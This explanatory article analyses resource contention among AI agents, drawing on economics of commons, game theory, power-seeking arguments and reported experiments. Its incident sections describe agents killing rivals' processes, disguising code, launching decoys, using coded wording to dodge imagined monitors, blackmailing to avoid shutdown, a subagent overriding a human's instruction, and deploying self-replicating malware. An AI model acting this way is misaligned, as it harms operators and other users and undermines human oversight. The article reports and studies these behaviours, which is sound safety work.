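# Resource contention among AI agents with self-maintenance objectives

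## What do AI agents share, and how does sharing fail?

Resource contention among AI agents occurs when several agents together need more of a resource than is available. Most of these agents are language models that run in a loop with tools and memory, so they can work towards a goal over many steps. Answering one chatbot question takes a little computing power for a few seconds, but an agent repairing a software fault may call its model dozens of times, run test suites and rewrite files. An operator may run many such agents on one machine and one account, where they compete for the same processors, quotas and money, even if nobody planned it.

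Computer scientists and economists have studied contention for decades. Language-model agents add users that can notice rivals, reason about them and act against them. Some agents may also have a self-maintenance objective, meaning they aim to stay in operation. This aim can come from an instruction, from training, or from needing to keep running to reach another goal. Whether it, or pressure to finish a task, leads agents to grab, hoard or sabotage depends partly on the agents and partly on the resource, since the same greedy act does lasting harm to some resources and almost none to others.

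### What an agent uses up

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, describe the usual loop, in which an agent sends its task and notes to a language model, often one hosted remotely by a provider. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use tools. If it requests tools, they run, commonly in a container (an isolated software environment) on the operator's own machine. Their output goes into the notes, and the loop repeats. Each model call uses GPU time in the provider's data centre and consumes tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure usage. It may also count against a rate limit, which caps the requests or tokens allowed to a user or group in a given time. Running the tools uses local processors, memory and disk.

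The resources that agents use most vary greatly by task. On a 24-core machine, Choi and colleagues found that agents answering questions from a stored collection of Wikipedia passages spent 62% of their time on local retrieval and kept an index of up to 98 GB in memory. Web-search agents spent about half their time waiting for outside web services, and coding agents waited mostly for the model. A web-search agent and a retrieval agent can therefore run side by side with little contention, but many retrieval agents running together soon run out of processor time.

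Money can also be a limited resource. The task instructions in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test of whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap software, give one agent a single GPU, eight processor cores, 64 GB of memory and a budget for model calls. That budget also covers the calls that power the agent itself, so whatever it spends on thinking leaves less for the model calls its work requires.

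### Which of these resources are commons

Economists usually sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether it is easy to keep people out. In McKean's two-by-two table, a sheep or a chocolate cake is a private good because one person's use leaves less for others and exclusion is easy. A forest or a fishery is a common-pool good because use also leaves less for others, but exclusion is difficult or costly. For agents, what happens to unused capacity matters just as much.

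| Resource | Does one agent's use leave less for the others? | Can someone shut an agent out? | What happens to unused capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls and tokens under a shared rate limit | Yes, until the limit resets | Yes, with a separate key or sub-limit for each agent | It expires |
| GPU and processor time | Yes, when the machine is busy | Yes, with a cap on each container | It expires |
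| Memory and disk space | Yes, while an agent holds it | Yes, with quotas | It stays free for the next user |
| Money or a fixed token budget | Yes, permanently | Yes, with separate budgets | It lasts until someone spends it, and never comes back |
| Files and tools | Hardly, for reading; yes, for writing or locking | Yes, with permissions | Does not apply |
| A renewable stock, such as a fishery | Yes | Only at high cost | It stays and can grow |

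The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave the term common-pool resource its standard meaning. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) applies it to any natural or man-made system large enough to make exclusion costly, though not impossible. Many users can draw on such a system, but each unit one user takes is unavailable to the others. Ostrom called taking these units appropriation, and the book's examples include mainframe computers, where users appropriate processing units. Ostrom's essay *Reformulating the Commons* adds the Internet, as well as government and corporate treasuries, whose units are budget allocations.

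Agents fit the definition of a commons least well on exclusion, because an operator can quickly give each agent its own key, whereas an ocean is very hard to close off. A shared quota is a commons because somebody set it up as one, and the agents using it cannot exclude each other. Exclusion is harder on a shared machine, where the operator must identify the agent causing the trouble before restraining it. *AgentLens* (2026) argues that existing controls often cannot identify that agent, because an agent's local work comes in bursts, through tools and the software framework around the model, and a controller without a view into that framework cannot trace contention to its source.

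The best-known experiments on greed among language models use a renewable stock, the last row of the table. GovSim (2024) simulates groups of models sharing such a stock, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) does the same with an energy reserve. *R^3-Bench* (2026) models a budget that is never replenished, but a single agent divides it among its own contest problems, so no other agent competes for it. Capacity that expires, which is what agents on one account or machine mostly share, gets less attention as a setting for strategic choice.

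That gap matters because a fishery rewards restraint and a rate limit does not. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) reviews the standard fishery model, in which the stock grows fastest at half of what its habitat can hold. Fish left in the sea can therefore increase later catches, but tokens left over when the minute ends are lost, so an agent that holds back while capacity is idle wastes them. A group of agents that drains a fishery may have misjudged how fast the stock regrows, or cared too little about later rounds. Neither error can arise with a limit that resets in full every minute, so draining a fishery does not show that the group would also overuse a rate limit. Nor does preserving a fishery show that agents would restrain themselves under a quota. Patient agents have this reason to protect a stock but not to hold back from a quota, because crowding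 it now does not shrink it later.

Money that agents leave unspent in a shared budget is still available later, but the budget doesn't replenish itself. The likely failure is an uncoordinated race to withdraw, which *Reformulating the Commons* describes for oil.

### From the fishery to the social dilemma

The oldest part of fishery theory does carry over to AI agents. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced the problems of overfishing to the sea's resources yielding no economic rent, meaning no surplus above the cost of catching the fish. Since nobody owns the fishing ground, boats keep joining as long as the average catch pays for the trip, until the surplus is gone. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, points out that this loss can happen without any physical depletion. A rate limit can lose value in the same way when agents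 waste time in queues and retries, even though nothing is depleted.

Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) gives the more famous account. It describes a pasture open to all, where each herdsman gains by adding another animal until the pasture is ruined. Karpoff thinks Hardin described the problem correctly but misidentified its cause. Hardin blamed growing demand in a finite world, whereas Gordon and later property-rights economists blamed the lack of exclusive rights. On their view, two users are enough to start the waste. The property-rights explanation is more useful for understanding AI agents because it predicts waste in small groups as well as large ones.

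Both stories describe a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting but all are worse off if everyone defects. Defecting means choosing to benefit oneself at the group's expense instead of cooperating. The smallest case is the two-player prisoner's dilemma, which Li and colleagues define by an ordering of four payoffs, T > R > P > S. T goes to a player who defects alone, R to each when both cooperate, P to each when both defect, and S to a player who cooperates alone. Because T exceeds R and P exceeds S, a player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, each gets P, which is less than the R they would have received by cooperating.

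### Five agents and one service

Suppose five agents share a service that slows down as they use it, so that each unit of use has a net value of 12 minus total use. An agent that uses x units when total use is X earns x(12 − X). The lecture chapter *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* solves the same game for competing firms.

The social planner benchmark is the calculated pattern of use that is best for the whole group. Total value, X(12 − X), peaks at 36 when X = 6 and each unit is worth 6. An even split gives each agent 1.2 units and a payoff of 7.2.

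This arrangement is not stable on its own. If four agents keep to 1.2 units, the fifth does best by taking 3.6. Each unit is then worth 3.6, so the defector earns 12.96 while the others fall from 7.2 to 4.32. At the planner's level of use, further use brings in 6 per unit but also lowers the value of the six units already in use by 1 each, so the group breaks even. The agent responsible bears only its own fifth of that loss, 1.2, so it gains by using more. In general, according to Li and colleagues, each of N users bears 1/N of the harm it causes.

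The agents settle instead at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Each agent does best by subtracting the others' total use from 12 and taking half of the result. If all five do this and each takes x units, then x = (12 − 4x)/2, so x = 2. Total use is 10 and each unit is worth 2, so each agent earns 4. Together they earn 20 out of a possible 36.

If agents can choose only 1.2 or 2 units, the game becomes a five-player prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 7.2 if all cooperate and 4 if all defect, while a lone defector gets 10.4 and a lone cooperator gets 3.36.

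With n agents, each takes 12/(n + 1) units in equilibrium and the total value is 144n/(n + 1)².

| Agents | Total use | Total value | Share of the planner's 36 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 11% |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 44% |
| 10 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 67% |
| 50 | 11.8 | 2.8 | 92% |

As the number of agents grows, total use approaches 12 and total value approaches zero, which is the loss of surplus that Gordon described. Use hardly rises after the first five agents, but most of the remaining value disappears between five agents and fifty. An operator who monitored only how busy the service was would see little sign of this loss.

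The example assumes that the agents choose once and care only for themselves, and the result depends on both assumptions. If the agents meet repeatedly and can see what the others take, each can threaten to return to the equilibrium for good after any defection. Li and colleagues show that this threat sustains cooperation when the weight on the next round relative to the present one is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is an agent's payoff from the best lone defection, R its payoff from cooperation and P its payoff at the equilibrium. With the figures above, T is 12.96 for five agents and the threshold is 0.64. For ten agents, the threshold rises to 0.75. An agent that exists for a single job may never reach a next round, in which case the threat does not deter it.

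Concern for others also reduces overuse, and a small amount has a large effect. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) models concern by adding a multiple of the group's total payoff to each player's own. With a multiple of 1, an agent gives another agent's loss half the weight of its own. For the five agents, this lowers total use from 10 units to 7.5 and raises total value from 20 to 33.75. No finite multiple lowers use to exactly 6 units, the optimum, because slight overuse near that point barely reduces the group's total value and still benefits the agent responsible.

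### Three failures that can look alike

A slow service or an empty budget is not enough to identify the cause, which may be that the agents ignored each other. In the example, an agent that believes itself alone takes 6 units, so five such agents take 30 and every unit has a large negative value. If each then adjusts to what the others took last time, all five drop to zero, find the service unused and take 6 again. These surges and lulls can occur without any selfishness. Choi and colleagues isolated the effect on real machines by replaying recorded model outputs, so that no agent could react to another. When they increased the request rate from one every two seconds to six a second, one retrieval task took 13.1 times as long, while the web-search tasks took at most 1.5 times as long. Faster model responses can make the contention worse. With two processor cores for the coding tools, the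 system held the tools back at their processor limit in 78% of scheduling periods, but in only 41% when the model took three times as long to respond, because slower replies spread out the tool runs.

Self-interested overuse is a different failure, in which an agent foresees the harm and takes the units anyway, as each of the five does when it settles on 2. This is hard to establish from results alone, as the energy-reserve experiment shows. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told each agent to protect its own electricity service, and under scarcity the groups drained the reserve on which their later service depended. They write that the path of the reserve resembles the choices of impatient optimisers. But the agents could not see one another's withdrawals, and poor foresight would also make the reserve fall.

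An agent deliberately interferes when it acts on its rivals instead of the resource, by stopping their processes, deleting their files or holding a lock it does not need. Ostrom noted this possibility among fishers, where a boat that finds a good site occupied must fight for it or travel on. In the five-agent example, agents have an incentive to interfere. If one agent disables another and the remaining four settle into their own equilibrium, each survivor's payoff rises from 4 to 5.76. Total value rises from 20 to about 23, although the disabled agent gets nothing. A measure of overall efficiency would count the sabotage as an improvement, so an investigator has to look at who lost and what act caused the loss.

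Experiments can distinguish ignorance, self-interest and interference by changing one condition at a time. If agents cut their use once they learn that others share the service and that their own use does harm, ignorance was probably the cause. If they continue despite knowing this, but stop when each is charged for the delay it causes, self-interest is the better explanation. Interfering acts should bring the agent no units directly and become rare when the rival is absent or capacity is plentiful. An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence of what it had noticed, though it may have been aware of a rival without mentioning it.

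The last case is hard to distinguish from a mistake. An agent that kills someone else's process, thinking it is a leftover of its own, does the same damage as a saboteur and leaves the same command record. To call the act hostile, an investigator needs evidence that the agent knew whose process it was and had some reason to want it stopped.

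## Why would an agent keep itself running or hold spare resources?

An agent that deliberately stops a rival's process may be protecting its own operation. A self-maintenance objective can come from several sources, and we would expect different behaviour from each.

An operator can instruct an agent to keep running, much as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told each of their agents to protect its own electricity service. Once the operator deletes the instruction, any behaviour it caused should stop.

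Training can also give an agent a tendency to keep going. Language models learn from human writing, in which people and many fictional robots try hard to stay alive, and later training may reward agents for not giving up. Such a tendency should appear even where survival doesn't help with the task. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, says that a digital mind built directly from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, but he urges caution because the copying or later changes could corrupt them. A language model is much less like any particular person than such a copy would be, so there is less reason to infer that it has human motives.

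An agent that places no value on its own existence still has an instrumental reason to keep running if its task would otherwise fail. It loses that reason when the task ends or when another copy can finish the work. Most of the theory concerns this instrumental reason, because it seems to require neither instruction nor a human-like motive.

### The instrumental argument

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture on the paper *The Basic AI Drives*, asks the audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If somebody turns it off, it plays no more games, so it will act to prevent shutdown. It will also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, since these help with almost any goal, and its goal gives it no reason to consider whoever loses them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms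 and could use money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following the logic. The argument depends on the robot caring only about chess.

Bostrom generalised the argument into the instrumental convergence thesis. Many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals because these raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, acquiring resources, keeping one's goals unchanged, reasoning better and improving technology.

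A modest goal does not necessarily limit how many resources an agent will use. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to recheck the count. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent will keep checking forever if doing so has no downside and it has nothing better to do. On a shared machine, an agent like this would not release its processors just because it had finished the job.

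The argument that an agent will try to survive is weaker for software. Bostrom notes that an agent able to copy itself need not care much about any one running instance, as long as something with the same goal continues. *Rational agents have universal drives* agrees that losing one of many copies is less catastrophic, but adds that each copy will usually still protect itself because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. An operator can often restart a language-model agent from its saved notes, which weakens the agent's reason to protect the running process but not its reason to hold resources, since the restarted agent will need them too.

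### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument with a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among states and collects a reward in each. The paper's running example has a starting state with three exits. One leads to permanent shutdown, another to a room with one state where the agent can stay forever, and the third to a room with two such states.

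They define the power of a state s as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, where each step counts γ times as much as the step before. R(s) is the reward for s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state in the larger room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of two draws.

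The result about behaviour rests on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, exchanging the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state where the agent could have stayed makes staying on the best choice. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore pairs with one that favours staying on, so shutdown cannot be best in more than half of the ways to arrange the same rewards over the states.

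*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the bound from "at least half" to at least three-quarters in the three-exit example. The agent can stay permanently in any of four states, including shutdown, and randomly shuffling their rewards puts the highest one on shutdown a quarter of the time. With many more alternatives, that share could be tiny. Perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

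These results rely on the strong assumptions that the environment is finite and the agent follows an exactly optimal policy. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. "Most" counts every shuffle equally, including any that no developer would train an agent on. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies, which need not be optimal.

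The bigger gap for contention is that the theorems do not model other agents. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes it from others. The theorems therefore support the claim about avoiding shutdown much better than the claim about hoarding.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

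Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, disputes the instrumental argument's quick step from resources being useful to an agent seeking them. A billion dollars would help most people reach their goals, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would require giving up too much and would probably fail. In the same way, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to hoard resources, because that would delay the delivery.

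Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were random. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds some biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving its desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. None of these is a bias towards survival as such. For example, an agent might choose between a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, and Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. More of the possible plans begin with roulette, so the bias towards later choices favours playing it.

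Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several values at once. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad also values other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank. Thorstad also challenges the theorems by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep. Turner and colleagues' method of counting states implies that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. Either they would, which gives developers an easy fix for the danger, or they would see that Dreamland is little different from shutdown, which means that counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

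The objection to counting shuffles seems right, because the number of reward functions that favour an act does not show how likely training is to produce one of them. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They concede that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find.

Thorstad mainly disputes, though, the claim that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad accepts that most people pursue money in ordinary amounts, and an agent that holds two GPUs when it needs one is much closer to that than to disempowering humanity.

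In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a reply to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the thesis is partly true but may predict little, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. Tarsney expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, but a coding agent on a rented server has little chance of that. However, the operator of a coding agent usually knows its task, which is a much better guide to what the agent has reason to do.

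### Hoarding without any wish to survive

An agent can want spare compute without valuing its own existence, fearing shutdown or being hostile to rivals, because a reserve can make it more likely to finish its task. Suppose the task needs eight hours of compute, and each hour there is a 10% chance that other users take the compute the agent needs, which ruins the job. The agent finishes with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it first secures a reserve that nobody else can use, it always finishes, a gain of 57 percentage points.

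The reserve's value depends on how long the job is and how much work a bad hour destroys. It raises the chance of finishing a one-hour task by only 10 percentage points, but an agent without a reserve finishes a 24-hour task just 8% of the time. If the agent can start again from scratch after a bad hour, it needs 13.2 hours on average. If it saves its progress every hour, it loses only the bad hour itself and needs 8.9. An operator who lets the agent save its progress therefore removes most of the reason to hoard without changing the agent's goals.

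Suppose ten such agents share a machine with 14 units of compute. Each always uses one unit and has a 10% chance in any hour of needing a second. If it can't get the second unit, its job fails and a new one replaces it. The agents can leave the four spare units in a common pool, to be assigned at random when there is a shortage, or individual agents can reserve units for themselves.

| Agents with a locked unit | Units left in the pool | Chance that an agent without a locked unit finishes | Average chance across all ten |
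|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 96% | 97% |
| 3 | 1 | 81% | 87% |
| 4 | 0 | 43% | 66% |

Locking up a unit always helps the agent that does it. If there is no penalty for doing so, all ten agents try, four succeed, and the average chance of finishing a job falls from 99.9% to 66%. Yet the machine has enough capacity to meet demand in nearly every hour, since average demand is 11 of its 14 units. Each locked unit sits idle nine hours in ten while other agents' jobs fail for lack of it.

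The first agent to lock up a unit gains only about 0.1 points, but the fourth gains 19. A small penalty for holding units can therefore deter agents when the pool is full but not when it is depleted. If the penalty is one point, no agent has reason to start. But once two agents hold units for any reason, a third gains about four points by doing the same, and more agents then follow.

### When restraint pays

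An agent can use the same self-interested reasoning to conclude that it should leave resources alone. Bostrom says that acquiring more may not be worthwhile for an agent whose rivals have similar powers, and that these strategic considerations are poorly understood.

One of them is retaliation. Omohundro describes an agent that changes its own goals so that it values punishing anyone who harms it, even when doing so leaves it worse off. Revealing this change makes its threat credible, which can deter others. As with the five agents sharing a service, repeated dealings can have a similar effect without any change of goals. Suppose the other agents on the shared machine respond to the first locked unit by scrambling for units on the next job too. The offender gained 0.1 percentage points, but if it does no better than average in the scramble, its next job has a 66% chance of success instead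 of 99.9%. Even a one-in-200 chance of a next job is then enough to make restraint the better choice. The threat works only if the others know who took the unit.

Agents can also put hoarded resources to use through trade. An agent that isn't using its locked unit could lend it in exchange for the same favour later, and if all the holders did this, the units would in effect be pooled again. The borrower might not return the favour, but Bostrom suggests that an agent could make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify that it had done so.

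An agent that wants to keep running can have a reason to take less of a resource that renews itself. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) simulates a fishery in which the fish left after each round double, up to the lake's capacity. If the agents catch 50 fish in total from a full lake of 100, the stock recovers fully, but if they catch 60, the remaining 40 grow back to only 80. Each of the five agents needs seven fish a round to stay in the game, so an agent that aims to last all twelve rounds has a reason to protect the stock, though this won't help if the others empty the lake. An agent with only one round left doesn't have that reason.

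### How far single models go to stay in operation

Thorstad doubts that capable language models would pursue a crude goal regardless of the harm. Given the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, GPT-4o refused to consider infecting people with tumours to speed up its research. But a model's description of what it would do is weaker evidence than its behaviour when it can act. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls simulated tests from 2025 in which models from across the industry took harmful actions, including blackmailing a user to avoid shutdown. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in the original blackmail tests.

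Rehm cites other work in which models resist replacement, and in which they sabotage an operator's attempt to shut down another model when doing so has no downside for them. Protecting another model is hard to explain as a means to one's own survival. A disposition learned in training explains it more easily, though a model might also expect the other model to be useful.

Prompts strongly affect these tendencies. In Rehm's simulations, seven of eight models favoured their own survival over a peer's, but one sentence of framing could move their acceptance of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Appeals to the community raised the models' willingness to leave far more than their willingness to remove another agent. A preference that changes this much with one sentence does not look like a fixed drive, so ordinary wording in an agent's instructions could matter a great deal.

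Test awareness makes the results harder to apply to deployed agents. A model that suspects a test may behave more carefully, or may treat drastic action as harmless because it believes nothing is real. Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated research project more often than any other model, and also most often remarked that it might be in a test. But it sabotaged the project at similar rates in runs with the remark (7 of 12) and without it (4 of 8). These samples are small, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

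## What have agents done when they met on the same machine?

The closest real case to a fight over shared resources happened at Anthropic, which described it in the June 2026 system card (a technical and safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems, and the software that launched them sometimes started several in the same working directory by mistake. Those agents shared files, utilities and API rate limits.

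In what Anthropic calls a multiagent turf war, many of the agents killed the others' running processes and tried to protect their own. Some disguised their processes or launched decoys, and some left scripts running in the background to kill duplicates.

Anthropic does not report which shared resource set off the killing. It may have been the rate limit, since each agent would have had something to gain from every rival it removed. It may also have been the files, since agents that kept overwriting each other's work would have had a reason to stop one another even with unlimited calls. Removing both motives would require a bigger quota for the calls and separate directories for the files.

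Some of the agents also did not realize that other agents were killing their processes. They assumed that automated guardrails were scanning their reasoning for forbidden keywords and stopping the processes, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". They were trying to get around what they took to be a safety control, which is arguably more worrying than retaliating against a duplicate. Anthropic says its monitoring found no "long-horizon strategic oversight evasion". That may well be right, but the disguised vocabulary was at least a short-term attempt to evade oversight that the agents had imagined.

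The killing could also have been a mistake, but that would not explain the disguises and decoys. The scripts that searched for duplicates suggest that some agents took the others for surplus copies, perhaps left over from their own work. An agent that thought it was only cleaning up after itself would have had no reason to hide.

### One case and no rate

Anthropic found the turf war through offline monitoring, an automated review of most of its internal traffic after the fact. It observed only one instance of agents killing each other's processes, and lists this behaviour as rarer than others it saw in less than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs). Many agents took part, but all because of the same launching fault, so they are not independent observations.

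The 0.01% figure is a poor measure of how agents behave when they meet, because most completions come from agents that work alone in their workspace. If 500 out of ten million completions came from agents that met by accident, and all 500 involved an attack, attacks would still make up only 0.005% of the total. The useful figure would be attacks per encounter, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of encounters.

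The same review found a case of interference through a chain of command instead of a shared directory. A subagent, which works under another agent, cited its supervisor's instruction as approval to edit a running job, although both agents had acknowledged that the human had told the subagent not to.

Only one turf war has been found, but others could have gone unnoticed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, thezvi doubts that the company's monitoring would reliably notice trouble. One evaluation gave models unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. According to thezvi, Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. A turf war in an internal test could be easier to miss, because it would do less visible damage than a break-in at another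 company.

The risk report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents, so the higher rating does not reflect a judgment about agents that fight over a directory. The report's eight routes to catastrophe include a model copying itself out of the company's control and a model undermining safety research. thezvi objects that this focus on intentional harm neglects harm that agents do incidentally while pursuing something else, which fairly describes the turf war.

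### Flooding a queue

Anthropic has also set up contention on purpose. In one experiment in its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a place as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one job for every 20,500 requests.

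A small number of agents can send that many requests. At 30 requests a second, one program sends 108,000 an hour, so 22 of them would send nearly 2.4 million.

Each agent has a reason to ask so often. If five agents each ask once a second and free places go to requests at random, each agent gets 20% of the places. If one of them starts asking 30 times a second, it sends 30 of every 34 requests and gets 88% of the places, while the others drop to 3% each. Once they all do the same, everyone is back at 20% and the system has to handle 150 requests a second instead of 5. As in the earlier example of five agents sharing a service, this can happen without any agent being hostile. An agent may not even have thought about the others, since it might also ask more often on a slow system with no other users.

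The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the huge number of requests may overstate the damage. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs an orderly queue would have accepted. If the system had room for only 120 jobs, the flood wasted a huge number of requests but hardly any capacity. Programs that automatically repeat failed requests can make real overloads worse, so operators limit retries.

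Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and motivations and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. In the five-agent example, an agent would benefit from breaking its promise to ask once a second if it could do so unnoticed.

### Two agents that kept each other busy

Agents can use up resources without competing for anything. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) presents 16 case studies of agents that could contact others, make plans and act across sessions without a human approving each action. Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, ran on the same owner's server. Someone other than the owner told them to reply to each other's messages. They exchanged messages for about an hour before both shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going.

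The number of tokens agents read in such a loop can grow faster than the conversation itself. Suppose each message is 200 tokens long and an agent rereads the whole conversation before each reply. After 100 replies, the conversation contains about 20,000 tokens, but the agents have read about a million. If three agents each answer every message from the other two, the number of new messages also doubles every round and passes a thousand after ten rounds.

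The person who started the exchange did not own the server it ran on, so they had little reason to stop it. Ash and Flux were following an instruction with no end point, and had no reason to hoard anything or harm each other. It is somewhat reassuring that they eventually ended the loop themselves, though an owner with a tight budget might have wanted them to end it sooner.

### Copies that make the same choice

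Copies of one model differ only in their context and the software around them. Anthropic found that when these are similar, the agents tend to act alike, even where they have many options. Human users of a shared system, by contrast, differ in habits and patience, which spreads out their demands.

In an early version of an experiment where agents built a computer game, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their code branches the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents each had to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects had similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

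Choosing the same story title is harmless, but the same habit can overload a shared system. If 30 agents chose among ten equally good servers the way they chose branch names, 18 would pick the same one, leaving others nearly empty. If they chose at random, each server would get three agents on average, and the chance of any server getting 18 or more would be below one in a billion.

Needing extra compute at the same time is just as harmful as hoarding it. In the earlier example of ten agents sharing 14 units of compute, 99.9% of eight-hour jobs finished when nobody hoarded, but that figure assumed that the agents' needs for a second unit arose independently. If all ten need it in the same hours, demand jumps to 20 units in one hour out of ten, and six of the agents go without a second unit. Each agent then has a 6% chance of failing in any hour, and only 61% of jobs finish. That is slightly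 worse than the 66% that finished with hoarding, even though every agent behaved well. An operator who plans capacity from average use would not foresee the problem, because average demand is still 11 units.

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

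It is strange for copies to fail this way, because two players certain to make the same choice can only both cooperate or both defect, and both do better if they cooperate. An agent that recognizes this has a reason to cooperate even in a single round. This reasoning fails under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. Anthropic reports in the system card that Mythos 5 favors causal decision theory less often than earlier models do in Newcomb-like problems, where an agent's choice is linked to a prediction of it, and that many recent models show the same trend. Such a model might use less of a shared quota because it expects its copies to do the same, though this is only a possibility, since answering decision theory puzzles is very different from sharing a quota.

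The same similarity could spread misbehaviour as well as demand. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), argues that when one copy starts to misbehave, other copies in the same situation are likely to follow. The behaviour may spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment may trigger it in all of them at once. The mathematics agents look more like the second case, because one launching fault put many of them into the same conflict. Anderson concludes that an AI monitor should always be a different model from the agents it monitors, ideally from a different family, so that it does not share their failures.

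### Three agents, one backend

The most detailed evidence on agents in open conflict comes from another Anthropic experiment, which the company says was inspired by behaviour in a real deployment. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same backend, the part of a program that runs on a server, in a new programming language. Each agent had a different target language, and none knew about the others at first. Each worked from its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the backend was on a fourth. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

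All the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were impeding them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own, using increasingly aggressive methods, including self-replicating malware. They shut down competing programs, disabled the other agents' accounts and disguised their own code as harmless or as another agent's.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

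| Outcome | What it means | Results that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out, for example by removing their access | With unsettled runs, most episodes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Passivity | All agents but one refuse to take part any longer | Some agents gave up and would not escalate |
| Truce | All agents agree to a resolution, by standing down or in another way | 98% of episodes for Mythos 5 |
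| Not settled | The conflict is still going on at the end | Dozens of episodes for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |

Mythos 5's 98% is about 118 of the 120 episodes. If the episodes are independent, sampling error alone would put the true share for this exact set-up between about 94% and 99.5%, so chance does not explain the difference from the older models.

But the figure counts only how runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before reversing the lockout and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic notes that Mythos-class models often lock out the others before they resolve the conflict productively, and that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. For someone who depends on the server, a truce after an hour of sabotage is much worse than an agent asking a human in the first minute. Measuring how much damage the agents did before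 they settled would be a better way to assess safety.

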